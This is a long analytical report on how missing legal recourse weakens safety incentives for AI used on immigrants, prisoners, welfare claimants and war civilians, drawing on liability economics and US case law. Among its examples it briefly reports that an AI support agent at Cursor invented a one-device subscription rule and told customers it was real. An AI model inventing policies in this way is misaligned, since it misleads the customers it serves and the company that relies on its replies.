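# AI used on people who cannot sue: what the missing legal recourse does to safety

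## What legal recourse does for safety, and who lacks it

Legal recourse is a practical way for a harmed person to obtain compensation, correction or a court order. Many of the people on whom governments, armies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) have little of it, including immigrants, prisoners, welfare claimants, civilians in war zones and people who use a foreign company's products. Liability economics, which studies how the prospect of a lawsuit changes behaviour, predicts that those who build or run a system will spend too little on its safety if the people it harms cannot make them pay. This prediction is hard to test because people who lack recourse usually lack political influence too, and either could explain why a system was badly tested.

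During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, officers detained a woman and scanned her face with Mobile Fortify, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) phone app that searches government records for a match. The app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* is based on testimony about the scans from an official of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a sister agency. ICE has told lawmakers that the app's answer is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and deserves more trust than a birth certificate.

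Three organisations are involved in the app, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the public list of AI systems at the Department of Homeland Security. ICE officers use the app, CBP owns and runs the matching models, and the technology company NEC supplies CBP. ICE has no contract with NEC and did not test the models itself. The woman bought nothing from any of the three organisations and could not refuse the scan. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects government documents on immigration, quotes a privacy analysis under which ICE gives people no opportunity to decline. A bank would have reason to fix an app that kept mistaking one customer for another, because it would lose some customers and hear from the lawyers of others. ICE and NEC lack that pressure because the people scanned are not their customers.

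### Cost and information

A lawsuit, or a complaint that somebody has to answer, imposes consequences on those who caused harm and alerts them that it occurred.

Legal recourse can improve safety through deterrence, the economists' term for the effect of expected legal costs on how much care someone takes. An agency that expects to pay for wrongful detentions has a reason to make a safety investment, meaning money, time and staff spent on preventing harm through testing, monitoring, human review and the correction of errors. How well this works in practice is less certain than the standard theory suggests. Justia's *The Basic Economics of Tort Liability* notes that information about what caused an injury is incomplete and expensive to get. (Tort law is the law of civil wrongs.) Someone held overnight after a bad match would have to show that she was held because of the match rather than the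 officer's own suspicion. CALI's law textbook *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* says that the extent of deterrence is debated and hard to measure, and that large organisations accept some liability as a cost of doing business. Some critics have gone further and denied that tort law influences behaviour in the way economists suppose.

In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira ask why physicians' organisations lobbied for strict liability when several countries considered reforming medical malpractice law in the 1990s. Under strict liability, a doctor pays for the harm he causes whether or not he was careless. Under the existing negligence rule, the patient had to show substandard care, so the change would in effect have made doctors lose more cases. Jacob and Shapira argue that doctors preferred strict liability because insurance covers damages but not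 a lost reputation. A negligence trial brings out whether the doctor could have avoided the harm and how he compares with his peers, which future patients may read about, while a strict liability trial establishes little more than that the treatment caused the harm.

According to Jacob and Shapira, bad news puts pressure on a firm only if it comes out, spreads to enough of the people who deal with the firm, comes from a source they believe, and leads them to blame the harm on the firm's own lack of competence or integrity. Courts can help at every stage. But Jacob and Shapira define the reputational penalty as lost future business, and a prisoner or a deported immigrant has no business to take elsewhere. When such people are harmed, the news has to reach someone else whose opinion matters to the organisation, such as a regulator, an employee or the agency that signs the contract. A feedback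 channel is any route by which news of harm, or its cost, reaches those who can fix a system. Lawsuits, appeals, complaints, lost customers and press reports are all examples.

A court case can expose an error without making anyone pay for it, as the Oregon woman's case did. Her lawyers filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to review whether a detention is lawful, on the day of her arrest, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The judge ordered the officers involved to appear in person and answer questions, and an official's testimony made the two wrong names public. But the petition challenged the arrest because it was made without a warrant or an individual finding of probable cause, and did not challenge the accuracy of face matching. Nothing in the case made anyone pay for the wrong names. In a secret settlement, by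 contrast, the defendant pays, but other victims and buyers learn nothing.

What would help depends on whether the people in charge know about the errors. If they don't, an audit, a complaints desk or a persistent reporter might do as much good as a court. If they know but face no consequences, more reports of errors will change little. At least one CBP official knew about the two names.

### Degrees of recourse

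Legal recourse is usually a matter of degree. In the worst case, the law allows no claim at all. Sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented, has this effect in some settings. So does the contractor defence, which protects a company from liability for doing what the government ordered or authorised.

A person may instead have a right that yields court orders but no money, as has happened so far in the Oregon case. ICE released the woman within days. In February 2026 the judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. It bars immigration officers from arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless they first have probable cause to think the person is likely to escape before they can get one. The judge also required a report on such arrests every thirty days. The government appealed in April. *Judge cites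 Eugene detainee's testimony in finding ICE not compliant* (Adame, 2026) reported that in November the same judge found that immigration officers had not obeyed the injunction. The injunction covers arrests, not the app, but the finding shows that a court victory does not always provide working recourse.

Other people have a full legal right to sue, but using it is too slow, expensive or dangerous. Jacobin's *The Fight Against the AI Systems Wrecking Lives* describes Robert Austin, a single father living in his car with his daughter in El Paso, Texas, who applied for food stamps, temporary aid and health insurance for her just before Christmas 2022. They were eligible, but the state denied them, and the helpline kept telling him to reapply with the same forms. A few months of food stamps are worth too little to cover a lawyer's fee, and a family living in a car needs them too urgently to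 wait for a lawsuit. Kevin De Liban, then a legal aid attorney in Arkansas, won case after case for people who had lost medical care or benefits because of AI systems, so the right did help claimants who found a lawyer like him. For an immigrant without secure status, the cost may matter less than the risk that a complaint will draw the attention of the agency that could deport him.

An appeal inside the agency would cost less than going to court. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026, eight months after officers began using Mobile Fortify, ICE had not established an appeal process for people who wanted to contest the tool's results. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that by July the Department of Homeland Security had generally filled in the safeguard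 entries for its high-impact systems, about three months after the government's deadline.

Finally, a person may not know that AI was involved. Mother Jones (2026) described a driver named Abdullahi who saw an immigration officer raise a phone to his face. He says the app pulled up the profile of someone called Ali. Someone whose benefit claim is scored in a back office sees no such sign. *Government Use of AI*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, finds that agencies often use such systems without the public's knowledge. This may be worse for safety than a right that carries no damages, because a court order with no money attached still produces information. If the victim blames bad luck or a rude clerk, no information comes out and the agency pays nothing.

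### Five settings

In this report, the vendor is the company that builds or sells the AI system, and the operator is the agency, army or company that uses it on people. A third-party victim is a person harmed by the system who neither bought nor chose it.

In immigration enforcement, companies such as NEC supply facial recognition technology, agencies such as ICE and CBP operate it, and taxpayers fund it. The people it misidentifies bear the consequences, and they can include citizens, since officers may scan anyone. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

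Welfare agencies buy software from private companies to decide who is eligible and to flag suspected fraud. Claimants bear most of the harm from errors, although EPIC notes that errors have also cost state governments millions, which gives operators some motive to care. EPIC cites an audit which found that a fraud detection system backed by Thomson Reuters had wrongly flagged 600,000 eligible claimants. It puts the system's accuracy at 46%. If that is the share of flags that were right, the system flagged about 1.1 million claims, and most of those flags were wrong.

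Prison authorities use public money to buy AI systems that monitor or assess the people they hold. A prisoner with a grievance usually has to take it first to the institution that operates the system. These systems can also harm people outside the prison, such as relatives who call or write.

When users are foreign, the vendor is often also the operator, offering a chatbot or other product directly to people in countries where it has no office and in languages its staff may not read. These users chose the product, so they are not strictly third-party victims. They can also stop using it, but whether anyone notices depends on how much revenue their country brings in.

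In war, contractors or a military's own engineers build systems that help find or select targets, and the armed forces operate them. Taxpayers of the state that carries out the strike pay for the system. The civilians near a target had no part in the purchase and normally cannot vote in that state.

The buyer and the person at risk are different people, except in the case of foreign users. A buyer can still demand safety on the victim's behalf. EPIC reports that after Michigan scrapped a faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud, the state required the new vendor to let an independent auditor monitor the replacement's accuracy. Legal recourse matters most when the buyer is not inclined to make such demands.

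### The claim and its rivals

The testable claim is that, among similar systems doing similar work, vendors and operators invest less in safety where harmed people have less legal recourse, and that this investment rises when people gain recourse and falls when they lose it. The claim is about what organisations spend and do, not whether their systems fail, which depends partly on luck.

At least five factors other than liability law could explain why systems are badly tested. Political priorities are probably the hardest to rule out. A government set on more deportations or lower welfare spending may accept errors to achieve them, and may also keep the victims out of court. Recourse and safety would then both be low, with neither causing the other. Separating the effect of recourse from that of politics requires cases in which the right to sue changed but the politics did not.

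If testing lags only because deployment is urgent, it should catch up once the rush is over, even without a lawsuit to force it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes testing that should have come before deployment but appears to have become a formality alongside it. Either haste or indifference would explain that pattern.

Secrecy is harder to separate from missing recourse because it is one reason people lack recourse. They cannot sue over a system they have never heard of. ICE used an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as in use, FedScoop reported. But secrecy could also do damage by itself, by keeping outside researchers, and perhaps the vendor's own engineers, from learning about failures.

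Poor data can spoil a system even when its makers have every incentive to get it right. Hurricane Score, an ICE algorithm that estimated how likely a person was to abscond, used the person's current level of supervision as an input. Lawfare explains that closer supervision raised the score, and a higher score could then justify even closer supervision. ICE introduced the tool in 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed in comments to FedScoop that it had not helped the agency as intended. If she is right, ICE dropped a poor tool for its own reasons, which counts a little against the idea that only legal recourse brings correction, although the correction was slow, taking about seven years.

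Some tasks are also technically difficult, whoever the victims are. WIRED reviewed records indicating that Mobile Fortify was not designed to identify people reliably in the street, according to a report excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. A lawsuit can't improve a bad photograph, but it might stop an agency from treating the result as definitive. According to the same report, the department launched the app without the usual scrutiny and approved it only after abandoning its own privacy rules. Politics, haste and technical difficulty therefore explain this case about as well as missing recourse does, and no single case can settle the matter.

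Different kinds of evidence rule out different rival explanations. Legal texts and rulings establish who can sue for what, but not how vendors respond. Laboratory experiments can change liability while holding everything else fixed, but the stakes are small and the choices artificial. Natural experiments estimate cause and effect from changes or differences in rules that the researchers did not make. They capture real behaviour, but often in fields far from AI. Inquiries and court records can reveal what officials knew and when, which helps to separate ignorance from indifference. Comparisons hold the technology roughly constant while recourse varies. Police face recognition is an obvious candidate for comparison, since people can sue over wrongful arrests, as the plaintiff in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* has done.

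Audits and tests across languages measure errors but not motives. Interviews record what people tried after they were harmed and what stopped them, but only for the people researchers can find. Official inventories list the testing that agencies report, which may differ from the testing they do. Counts of known harm need the most care, because many errors come to light through complaints and lawsuits, and a system may look safer because its victims cannot complain.

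## Theory: what liability economics predicts when victims cannot sue

Economic theory predicts that vendors and operators will underspend on safety when their victims cannot sue. The prediction rests on a little algebra that economists worked out in the 1970s. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the work in this field, including some on when liability is not worth having.

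### The accident model

Whoever runs a risky activity spends x on care, such as testing. Spending more makes an accident less likely, though each dollar helps less than the one before. If p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm it does, the best level of care for society is the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Spending beyond that level would make an accident still less likely, but each extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

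Under strict liability, an operator's own expected cost is also x + p(x)h, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. An operator that pays only a share q of the harm minimises x + q·p(x)h and so takes less care.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency spends x million dollars a year on care in using its face-matching system, and that the system does expected harm of 100/x million dollars a year. If the agency expects to pay for a fraction q of that harm, it minimises its total cost, x + 100q/x, by spending 10√q million dollars on care.

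| Share of harm the operator pays (q) | Care | Expected harm | Care plus harm | Harm prevented by the last dollar of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 25 | $4 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 50 | 52 | $25 |

As q falls from 1 to 0.04, the agency's own cost falls from 20 to 4, while the total cost to society rises from 20 to 52. At q = 0.04, the agency rejects a test that would prevent $20 of harm for every dollar spent, because it would save only 80 cents of that itself.

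An operator could pay only 4% of the harm, because a victim has to get past several obstacles before anyone pays. This would happen if half of the victims learn that a system was involved, 40% of those find a lawyer, 40% of those win, and the damages cover half of what they lost. Damages are quite likely to be low for harms like a wrongful night in a cell, where most of the loss is not financial. Shavell notes that courts find such losses hard to measure.

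Problems of proof can reduce the share to zero. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the chance that it caused the loss is above 50%. Suppose that bad matches cause 40% of an agency's wrongful detentions and nobody can tell which 40%. Every victim then loses in court. Shavell describes an alternative in which the defendant pays each victim for 40% of their harm, which would restore the incentive.

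Courts could also correct for a low q by raising damages. If only one victim in 25 gets paid, an award of 25 times the harm makes the operator's expected payment equal to the harm. Shavell thinks this is the main good reason for punitive damages. Higher awards don't help, however, when the law bars victims from suing at all.

The exact figures in the table depend on the assumed harm curve of 100/x, under which cutting the operator's share by 96% cuts its spending by 80%. Operators should still take cheap, obvious precautions even when q is very low. If a single test costs 1 and prevents harm of 50, an operator that pays 4% of the harm still buys the test, because it avoids paying 2. So where an agency has skipped such a test, missing recourse explains it only if the agency's share is below 2% or the agency didn't know what the test would prevent. Haste or indifference may be a better explanation.

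Most accident law uses negligence rather than strict liability, which changes the prediction. Under negligence, an operator pays nothing if it took the care that a court considers due. If courts set the standard at 10, an operator with q = 0.5 still meets it, because doing so costs 10 and falling short costs at least about 14. At q = 0.25 the two options cost the same. Below that, the operator stops meeting the standard, and its spending on care drops from 10 to less than 5. Shavell reports the same pattern for defendants who cannot pay in full: under negligence, they take less care only once their assets are well below the harm. A modest loss of recourse may therefore change nothing, and a study comparing people who can sue easily with people who can sue with some difficulty could miss the effect.

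Negligence liability also does not limit how much of a risky activity people do. Courts consider how carefully someone drove, but seldom whether the trip was necessary. An agency that took due care with every face scan would pay nothing for the remaining errors, however many people it scanned.

In Shavell's fuller model, victims can take care too, as a pedestrian does by looking before crossing. People who cannot sue have a strong reason to protect themselves, and this may offset some of the injurer's carelessness. But the woman scanned in Oregon could do nothing to make the app's match more accurate, and carrying papers might not have helped her, since ICE trusts the app more than a birth certificate.

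### When the operator does not hear of the harm

An operator that cares about the people it harms as much as about its own budget would spend 10 if it knew the full harm. But if it learns about harm only from reports, which cover 4% of the harm, and takes them at face value, it believes that the harm is 4/x. It then spends 2 and causes harm of 50, the same as an operator that knows the full harm but pays for only 4% of it.

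An operator that takes complaints at face value will underestimate the harm. If it knew that it heard about one case in 25, it could multiply the number of complaints by 25 to get the right total. In practice, it rarely knows the fraction, and a well-run system also produces few complaints.

If both effects apply, and the operator hears of 4% of the harm and pays for 4% of what it hears about, it acts as if it were liable for 0.16% of the harm. Care falls to 0.4 and harm rises to 250. This is the worst case, and it requires the two percentages to be separate. If the operator hears of harm only through lawsuits and pays in full whenever someone sues, the 4% applies only once and care is 2.

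An operator's spending alone does not show whether it is unaware of the harm or knows about it but is unaccountable. A full audit could show which, because a well-meaning operator that learned of the harm would raise its spending from 2 to 10, while one that already knew would stay at 2.

### Where to set the threshold

Operators also make choices that cost them almost nothing, such as how sure a system must be before it flags someone. For example, a welfare agency might use software to estimate each claimant's chance of fraud. If catching a fraudster is worth 1,000 and a false accusation costs its victim 3,000, flagging someone with chance p of fraud benefits society when 1,000p is more than 3,000(1 − p), or when p is above 75%.

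An agency that bears 4% of the victim's cost counts a false accusation as a loss of 120. If p is the probability that a claimant committed fraud, the agency flags anyone for whom 1,000p is more than 120(1 − p), or p above about 11%. When it flags a claimant with a 20% chance of fraud, the agency expects to gain 104, while society expects to lose 2,200. Among people at the agency's threshold, about eight are innocent for every one who is guilty.

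The software is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy at telling fraudsters from honest claimants. A vendor could have tested it thoroughly, and auditors who examined the model but ignored the threshold would find nothing wrong.

Missing recourse and politics can produce the same threshold. A government that bears the full 3,000 for each false accusation but values a caught fraudster at 25,000, because it has promised voters a crackdown, would also flag everyone above about 11%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two values, so we cannot tell from it alone whether the agency undervalued the innocent or overvalued the catch. A change in the right to sue would separate the two explanations. The agency that bears 4% of the cost should raise its threshold when its victims gain recourse, while the government that already bears the full cost has no new reason to change its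 threshold.

### Regulators, and defendants who cannot pay

If lawsuits reach so little of the harm, a regulator could require the testing instead. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two methods on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, how likely they are to be sued, and what each method costs to run. Liability does well when firms understand their own risks better than any inspector could, which is probably true of companies that build matching models. Regulation does better when defendants can escape suit or cannot pay for the harm. In the formal model in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), neither method alone produces the right amount of care, and using both is generally best.

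Victims make good enforcers when they know who hurt them and how badly. Shavell's example of the opposite is an odourless carcinogen, which the state is more likely to notice than the victims are. A claimant who doesn't know that software has scored them is in much the same position, so the theory implies that a regulator should handle the case. But the operator is often the state, and its regulator may be part of the same agency. The Department of Homeland Security reportedly dropped its own privacy rules before it approved Mobile Fortify.

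Regulation also helps when claims are too small to be worth bringing. Shavell gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100, suing costs the victim 200, and spending 1 on care would cut the chance of an accident from 100% to 1%. No victim sues, because suing would cost more than the victim could recover. The injurer therefore takes no care, and the loss is 100 every time. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would be 4. A family refused a few months of food stamps is in a similar position. Not suing makes sense for the victim but leaves everyone who comes after her worse off. Victims can also sue too often. Shavell suspects that much litigation over car accidents is wasted, because drivers already have good reason not to crash.

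A defendant without enough money to pay for the harm behaves like one with a low q. A start-up with $4 million that could do $100 million of damage takes care as if its share were 4%, because a court can take only what it has. It also has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover pays mostly to insure $90,000 of losses he would never have had to bear.

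One remedy is to hold a richer party responsible for the poorer one, as courts do with employers and their employees. For a small AI vendor, the richer party is usually the agency that hired it. But sovereign immunity may protect the agency, and then the victim can sue only the vendor, which lacks the money to pay. Lawmakers can also require insurance or tax the expected harm. A firm with $100,000 in assets cannot pay for an accident that does $1 million of harm, but if the chance of the accident is 1%, it can pay a tax equal to the expected harm of $10,000.

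### Markets, and buyers who are not the victims

Customers can punish a firm without going to court. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for many widely sold products, the threat of lost sales and safety regulation already prompt most of the care that lawsuits could. By product liability they mean a manufacturer's liability to its own customers. Its safety benefit is only what it adds to the care a firm would take anyway, and its costs are large, averaging more than a dollar in legal expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim. Polinsky and Shavell looked at research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no statistical evidence that product liability had improved the safety of any of them.

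The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They point out that those studies measured the effect of moving from ordinary negligence to the stricter rules that American courts adopted in the 1960s. None examined what happens when injured customers cannot sue at all. The professors also doubt that the other pressures would stay as strong without lawsuits, because reporters and regulators learn about dangerous products partly from court cases. Markets can also react slowly. Bridgestone/Firestone's defective tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Goldberg and Zipursky consider aircraft a poor test because the engineering that keeps a plane flying also keeps it from crashing. They cite a 1983 study in which executives of large firms told interviewers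 that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave them no clear direction.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They add that their critics ignored the cost of the system and cited no study showing that product liability had reduced accident rates. Both this complaint and Goldberg and Zipursky's about the missing comparison are fair. Neither side had a measurement of what happens to safety when a whole group of people cannot sue, as is true of many people in this report.

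This dispute matters less for people scanned in the street, because Polinsky and Shavell exclude them from their argument. In their example, a pizza parlour loses business if its pizza poisons customers, but probably loses none if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. They also note that Exxon took in $22.2 billion in the quarter when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and $23.6 billion in the next. One quarter's revenue proves little, as oil prices move for many reasons. They conclude that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, so even prominent sceptics of product liability expect markets to fail to protect third-party victims.

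An agency that buys face-matching software will complain if the app is slow or crashes, but it cares about a misidentification only to the extent that the error harms the agency. Even an agency that cared a great deal might not get safer software. In Shavell's model, when buyers know the average risk of a type of product but cannot tell one firm's version from another's, no firm can charge more for being careful, so without liability firms take no care. To reward a safer vendor, an agency would have to run its own tests or require someone else's, and ICE did not test the matching models it relies on.

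### Governments as defendants

The model assumes that the operator wants to keep its costs down. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, objects that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones, so the usual argument that paying compensation improves behaviour doesn't apply to them. Taxpayers fund the damages, and the official who approved the system may lose nothing. An agency could therefore pay for every dollar of harm and still spend 2 on care.

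Levinson's objection is serious, but it probably goes too far if it means that money never matters. Damages hurt officials politically when they use up funds that officials wanted to spend on something voters would notice. How much they hurt depends on whose budget pays. If a central treasury covers the judgments, they may hardly affect the agency. If the money comes out of the agency's own operating budget, the standard prediction should hold better. The objection doesn't apply to vendors, which are private companies, so the original argument still applies to them. If Levinson is right, giving victims the right to sue should change what vendors do more than what agencies do.

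Levinson's point also implies that it matters whether victims can vote. Welfare claimants can, even if there are few of them. Civilians in another country's war and most immigrants facing deportation cannot vote in the country whose officials run the system. Where victims can neither sue nor vote, political pressure has to come from other people who take up their cause.

An agency can still learn things from a lawsuit that its own records don't show. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor who studies lawsuits against the police, has argued that suits bring out allegations and evidence that departments' internal reporting misses, and that departments can use them to find problems in training or supervision. But a department has to collect and read this information, and she found that many did not. Paying damages won't produce this benefit by itself if the office that pays never tells the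 people who run the system what went wrong.

### When less liability is better

An operator can also face too much liability. In the first illustration, an operator that paid four times the harm it caused would spend 20 on care and cause harm of 5. The total of 25 is the same as when it pays a quarter of the harm. With fraud flags, an agency charged four times the victim's loss would wait until it was 92% sure of fraud and would let many real fraudsters go.

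Defendants can take more care than the law requires even when courts are not hostile. Shavell shows that they tend to do this when courts make random errors in judging how careful somebody was, because the extra care gives them a margin of safety against a wrong verdict. AI is new enough that nobody can be sure what a court will consider reasonable testing.

Liability may also discourage innovation. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) argues that courts judge familiar technologies more easily than new ones. If courts are biased against unfamiliar risks, firms will have less reason to introduce a new product that carries such a risk, even if it is safer overall. A fraud model could in principle make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it replaces but attract more lawsuits, because its mistakes are unfamiliar and all come from one system.

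This is mainly an argument against giving people unlimited rights to sue, whereas the people in this report mostly have too few. But it affects how to read the evidence. If an organisation spends less on care after its victims lose the right to sue, it may be cutting precautions that protected it from lawsuits without preventing harm. The fall in spending is worrying if harm also rises.

### Recent work on AI liability

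The current debate about AI liability is mostly about companies' responsibility to people who can in principle go to court, such as their customers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, reports that a central dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable for what their AI agents do or liable only when they were careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the company was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring the system. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks the opacity of AI is less of an obstacle than people assume. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without looking at the software. Fault is harder to infer from a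 single wrong match, because even a carefully built and monitored system produces some.

Developers can also escape responsibility when other companies and people are involved. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how contract terms limit what AI developers owe, and how a "human in the loop", someone who takes part in each decision, can take blame that would otherwise fall on the developer. This person might be an officer holding a phone or a caseworker clicking "approve". They seldom know how the system fails, so they cannot correct it very well, but the developer can still blame their judgement.

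Splitting liability weakens the incentive to take care even when victims do get paid. Shavell shows that if two parties both affect the risk and each pays a fixed share of the harm, both take too little care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A negligence rule avoids this in theory, because a careless party owes everything when the other has been careful. The vendor and the agency could also agree in their contract on the level of care that keeps their joint bill lowest, but that helps victims only if the bill includes the harm to them.

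*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts liability proposals into ordinary tort liability, immunity for companies that accept audits and publish information, and funds that compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. If a vendor's victims are prisoners or deported immigrants who cannot sue, the vendor already has much of that immunity without giving anything in return, so it has little reason to accept an audit to get more. A compensation fund would help the victims. Whether it would also improve safety depends on who pays into it and whether anyone studies the claims.

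Haykel also collects incidents in which companies corrected themselves without losing in court. In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device. Many customers cancelled, and the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, and Amazon quickly changed the software after news outlets reported it. Cursor's users could leave, and a child in danger attracts reporters. A man whom an app has mistaken for somebody called Ali can neither take his business elsewhere nor count on press coverage.

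### When missing recourse should not reduce safety

When victims cannot sue, the theory predicts poor safety only if nothing else makes the operator notice the harm or pay for it. Several things other than lawsuits might do this.

People who cannot sue get some protection if the vendor also sells the same product for use on people who can. Suppose a vendor that spends x on the safety of a face-matching model does harm of 100/x to each of two groups, and pays for all of the harm to the first group but only 4% of the harm to the second. It minimises x + 104/x by spending about 10.2, so the second group suffers harm of about 9.8, compared with 50 if the vendor built a separate model for it. Spending about 14.1 would be best for both groups together, but would only reduce the harm to each to about 7.1. The protection covers only what the groups share. An agency that uses a bank's matching model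 can still set its own threshold, use worse photographs and skip the human check. The theory therefore predicts smaller gaps in the quality of shared models than in how different operators use them.

A strong regulator can replace the missing lawsuits if it can find errors without waiting for complaints and can stop the operator from using the system. For a government system, this requires some independence from the officials who want it running. A regulator that relies on victims to come forward will have the same gaps as the courts.

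Insurers can reward good testing with lower premiums. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, suggest linking AI premiums to safety standards and certification, and making insurance compulsory for some uses. But they observe that in many industries liability rules create the demand for insurance. A company that nobody can sue has no liability to insure. Insurers are therefore a weak substitute for lawsuits unless the law requires cover and gives victims a claim to be paid from it, or the company needs insurance anyway because of its other customers.

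Finally, the buyer may suffer from the errors too. In the fraud example, suppose that each false accusation also wastes staff time worth 500 to the agency. The agency's threshold rises from about 11% to 38%, while the socially best threshold rises only from 75% to 78%. The gap shrinks from about 64 percentage points to about 40, even though no one sues. This protects victims only to the extent that the errors that hurt them also hurt the buyer. An army has a strong reason to fix a targeting system that might mistake its own soldiers for the enemy, but a much weaker reason to fix errors that kill only civilians.

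## Legal texts and rulings: which claims are barred in each setting

How much harm an operator expects to pay for depends first on which claims the law allows. Most of the people in this report have some legal claim. In the United States, someone whom federal agents wrongly detain can often seek damages from the government, a state prisoner can sue his guards, and a family that loses its benefits can demand a hearing. But they usually have no claim against whoever decided how much to test the AI system.

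### Suing the federal government

Congress waived the US government's sovereign immunity for many injury claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946. The Act lets a person sue the United States if a federal employee's negligent or wrongful act would make a private person liable under state law. The victim must first file a claim with the agency and may have to wait six months for an answer. A judge then hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages, as The Marshall Project's *ICE Wrongfully Arrested Him* (2026) explains. The ban on punitive damages rules out Shavell's remedy of raising awards when few victims get paid. Despite these limits, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has filed 54 FTCA claims over immigration enforcement during the second Trump administration.

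Of the exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act, the one for "discretionary functions" probably matters most for AI. It keeps the government immune when its employees make policy-based choices, even bad ones. How thoroughly to test a face-matching app before giving it to officers looks like such a choice, so a court might well dismiss a claim that ICE tested too little. The same person's claim that an officer arrested them without legal grounds has a better chance, because the Act expressly allows suits for false arrest by federal law enforcement officers.

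A binding rule on testing would change this. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine that federal officials had allegedly licensed without obtaining the test data their own rules required. The Supreme Court let the family's suit go ahead because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. If the law required an agency to test a matching model before using it, the agency could not defend skipping the test as a policy choice.

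Two further exceptions cover the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime and any claim that arises in a foreign country. Together they bar nearly every FTCA claim by civilians injured in US strikes abroad. The military can offer condolence payments, but no one has a legal right to them. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that active-duty American troops also cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Researchers have since used this rule to study how doctors treat patients who cannot sue. Wright (2026) points out in *When You Are Injured on Active Duty* that an injured soldier may still be able to sue a contractor.

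Even a successful claim may cost ICE little, because the Treasury pays most FTCA judgments from a central fund, not from the agency's operating budget. Levinson's objection is strongest in these cases.

### Suing the officer

Congress has authorised people to sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, but it has passed no equivalent for federal officials. The Supreme Court partly filled that gap in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971) by letting a man sue the federal drug agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. Over the next decade the Court allowed two more kinds of claim, for sex discrimination in federal employment and for neglect of a federal prisoner's medical needs, and it has allowed no others since.

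*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made it almost impossible to bring new kinds of constitutional damages claims against federal officers. The owner of a bed-and-breakfast near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had come onto his property in pursuit of a guest and thrown him to the ground. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Under *Egbert*, a judge must refuse to create a new damages claim if there is even one sound reason to leave the matter to Congress, and the existence of another remedy is reason enough. Here, that remedy was the Border Patrol's own complaints process. The owner had no right to take part in it and could not appeal its outcome to a court. A weak complaints process can therefore prevent victims from suing for damages, even if it never corrects anything.

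Gregory Cui, a lawyer for a federal prisoner who said guards had beaten him, told The Marshall Project that federal prisoners have a remedy if staff withhold their medicine but none if staff punch them in the face. The medical claim may also be narrowed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Nielsen v. Watanabe*, brought by a man who says a federal detention centre left his broken tailbone untreated. *Federal Employee Urges High Court To Reject Damages Under Bivens* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the nurse he is suing told the Court it had refused to extend *Bivens* for 45 years, across 13 cases. Someone wrongly detained because of a face scan would need such an extension, which the Court has refused in much more sympathetic cases. In 2020 it rejected a claim by the parents of a 15-year-old boy whom a Border Patrol agent had shot dead.

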